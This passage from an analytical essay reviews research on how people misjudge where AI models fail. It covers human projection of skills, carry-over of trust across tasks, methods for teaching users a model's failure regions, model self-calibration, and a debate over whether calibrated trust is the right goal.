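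|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B), a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best when users required 50% confidence and worst when they required 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can do worse in high-stakes use because people become overconfident in it.

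The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions a model got wrong, and the scaling removes the effect of how many there were. People gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, compared with 61% for Alpaca. That difference is tiny, and a cautious user could still be harmed less by using GPT-4 if it failed fewer questions. The scores do show that people had little idea which questions any of these models would fail.

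### Why a hard success can mislead

People often judge an AI model as they would judge another person, which *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) calls human projection. This makes sense when judging people because their skills tend to build on each other, so someone who can solve a hard algebra problem can almost certainly do simple arithmetic. An AI model's skills don't necessarily build this way, so a model that solves the algebra problem may still get the arithmetic wrong.

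Suppose a user thinks that a strong problem-solver gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, that a weak one gets 60% and 10%, and that a new AI is equally likely to be either. If the AI answers one hard question correctly, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is strong to 86%, and her estimate of its accuracy on easy questions from 78% to 90%. If it instead gets one easy question wrong, she should lower her estimate of its accuracy on hard ones from 35% to 16%. These estimates follow from her assumptions, but they will mislead her if the AI gets 66% of both easy and hard questions right.

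Dreyfuss and Raux compared ChatGPT 3.5 with people on 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, and ChatGPT's accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder. For each 10-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, their estimates fell by about 3 points, compared with 6.5 points among 222 participants who predicted another person's performance. The first group also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem, and gained more when it solved a hard one.

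In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while the human was right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was to use the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. If the two kinds were equally common, this policy would be right 72% of the time, compared with 66% for always using the AI.

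At the end of the experiment, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a chatty, humanlike style, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". With the humanlike AI, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% with the black box. Each problem was coloured blue or green to show its type, so participants had an easier task than most users face.

Mistakes that look stupid can make people less likely to use a chatbot at all. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents wrong answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some saw errors that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others saw equally useless answers that were further from the question, such as advice about baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles,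 but only 3.3% (about 15 people) and 1.3% (about 6) went on to use it.

People react the same way to machines that only detect things. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people lowered their ratings of an AI by about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when the person was easy to see. Penalizing an obvious miss more heavily seems reasonable for a train that must not hit anyone, unless people also treat the miss as evidence of how the AI performs in scenes that are difficult for humans.

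### One impression for many tasks

The accuracy figures for GPT-4 and ChatGPT 3.5 are now out of date, and direct replications of these two studies with newer models are hard to find. The closest recent experiment avoids outdated accuracy figures by using scripted answers. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. It was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten problems. On each problem, people chose between the AI's answer and their own, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's accuracy.

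People carried their impressions from one task to the next. Those whose final estimate in one task was 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher. Someone who had correctly learned the 90% figure would start the next task about 18 points more optimistic than someone who had learned the 30% figure. Within each task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied.

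Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. This seems too strict, because the same system did all three tasks and good performance on one could reasonably suggest good performance on another. People's slow adjustment is harder to defend, because it leaves them relying on a poor first guess for longer. The earlier *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

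In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used an AI agent, a system that carries out actions as well as answering questions, for five everyday tasks. They gave it wide freedom when it was offering advice or when little was at stake, but wanted to confirm actions that they couldn't undo or that other people would see. The students could judge the stakes by looking at the task, but not the agent's reliability, so the study doesn't show that they would have noticed where the agent was weak.

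### Teaching users where a model fails

If users are unlikely to find the boundary by themselves, someone who has tested the model can try to teach it to them. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a way of choosing examples for this. It assumes that people treat a new case like the similar cases they remember:

1. For each test example with a known answer, the software works out whether the person or the AI is likely to do better.
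2. It looks for an example, and a region of similar ones around it, that would reduce the person's errors most if she applied the lesson to the whole region.
3. The person answers that example, then sees the correct answer, how the AI did, and what characterises the region.
4. She writes down whether to trust the AI in that region and how to recognise it.

The software then looks for the example that would be most useful next, given what she has already learned. Writing the lesson down requires her to state the condition, which users of language models often cannot do by themselves.

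Mozannar and colleagues tested this with online workers who answered questions by combining information from several passages of text. About half of those who received the teaching correctly identified where the AI failed, and that half performed better afterward. This is encouraging, but those workers may also have been more careful or more able. For a developer, the relevant comparison is between everyone who received the teaching, including those who missed the lesson, and everyone who didn't.

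The method also depends on the software's measure of similarity matching the user's judgment. Two contract questions may be similar by the software's measure but look unrelated to the user, and then she won't apply the lesson from the first to the second.

Developers can describe an AI's strengths and weaknesses to users, who then don't have to infer them from examples. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes that developers test an AI, find groups of cases on which it does unusually well or badly, and show users short descriptions of how it performs on each group. These descriptions can tell users about conditions they would not have discovered themselves. But a description such as "often wrong when the relevant clauses are far apart" is still little use to someone who can't tell how far apart the clauses are. The software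 would help more if it measured the distance and displayed a warning.

### Models that state their own limits

A language model can state its confidence in any answer, but this helps users only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that language models were overconfident about which tasks they could solve, and stayed overconfident as they worked through tasks with several steps. More capable Claude models predicted their own success better, but this pattern did not hold for GPT or Llama models. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason not to assume that they do.

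A user could adjust for a model that is consistently overconfident, as she could for a detector. But to decide which answers to check, she needs the model to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply the idea of calibrated trust far too widely. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is injured. Perfectly calibrated trust in the AI's judgement of distance would not have helped, because the hiker needed to ask whether to look for shelter, turn back or wait.

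Benk and Sokol base their argument on a distinction between small and large worlds. In a small-world problem, people know the options and possible outcomes, and someone can say which answer was correct, so trust in an aid can match its accuracy. In a large-world problem, people may not know all the options or even what they want, and talking to the AI may change their goals. Trust then has no fixed record of right and wrong answers to match. Benk and Sokol want AI to help people work out what the decision is and how to approach it, and want researchers to judge that process as well as the outcome.

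The target detector belongs in the small world, since a vehicle is either in the scene or not. Many uses of language models fall outside it. For example, someone who asks whether to change careers will never find out whether the advice was "correct", so a figure for its reliability would mean very little.

But large decisions usually include smaller questions. The hiker still needed to know whether the AI was right about the distance, and someone considering a new career may ask it about salaries or entry requirements. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that appropriate trust makes people aware of both an AI's potential and its limits, which should reduce misuse and disuse. That is still a good reason to calibrate trust in the answers to these smaller questions, even though the review found no agreed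 definition of appropriate trust. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

Users still need to know when to rely on an AI that has a larger role, such as helping them frame decisions. It might raise the right considerations for a hike but overlook important ones for a medical treatment. Researchers would find it much harder to measure whether the AI had overlooked something important than whether a detector had missed a truck.
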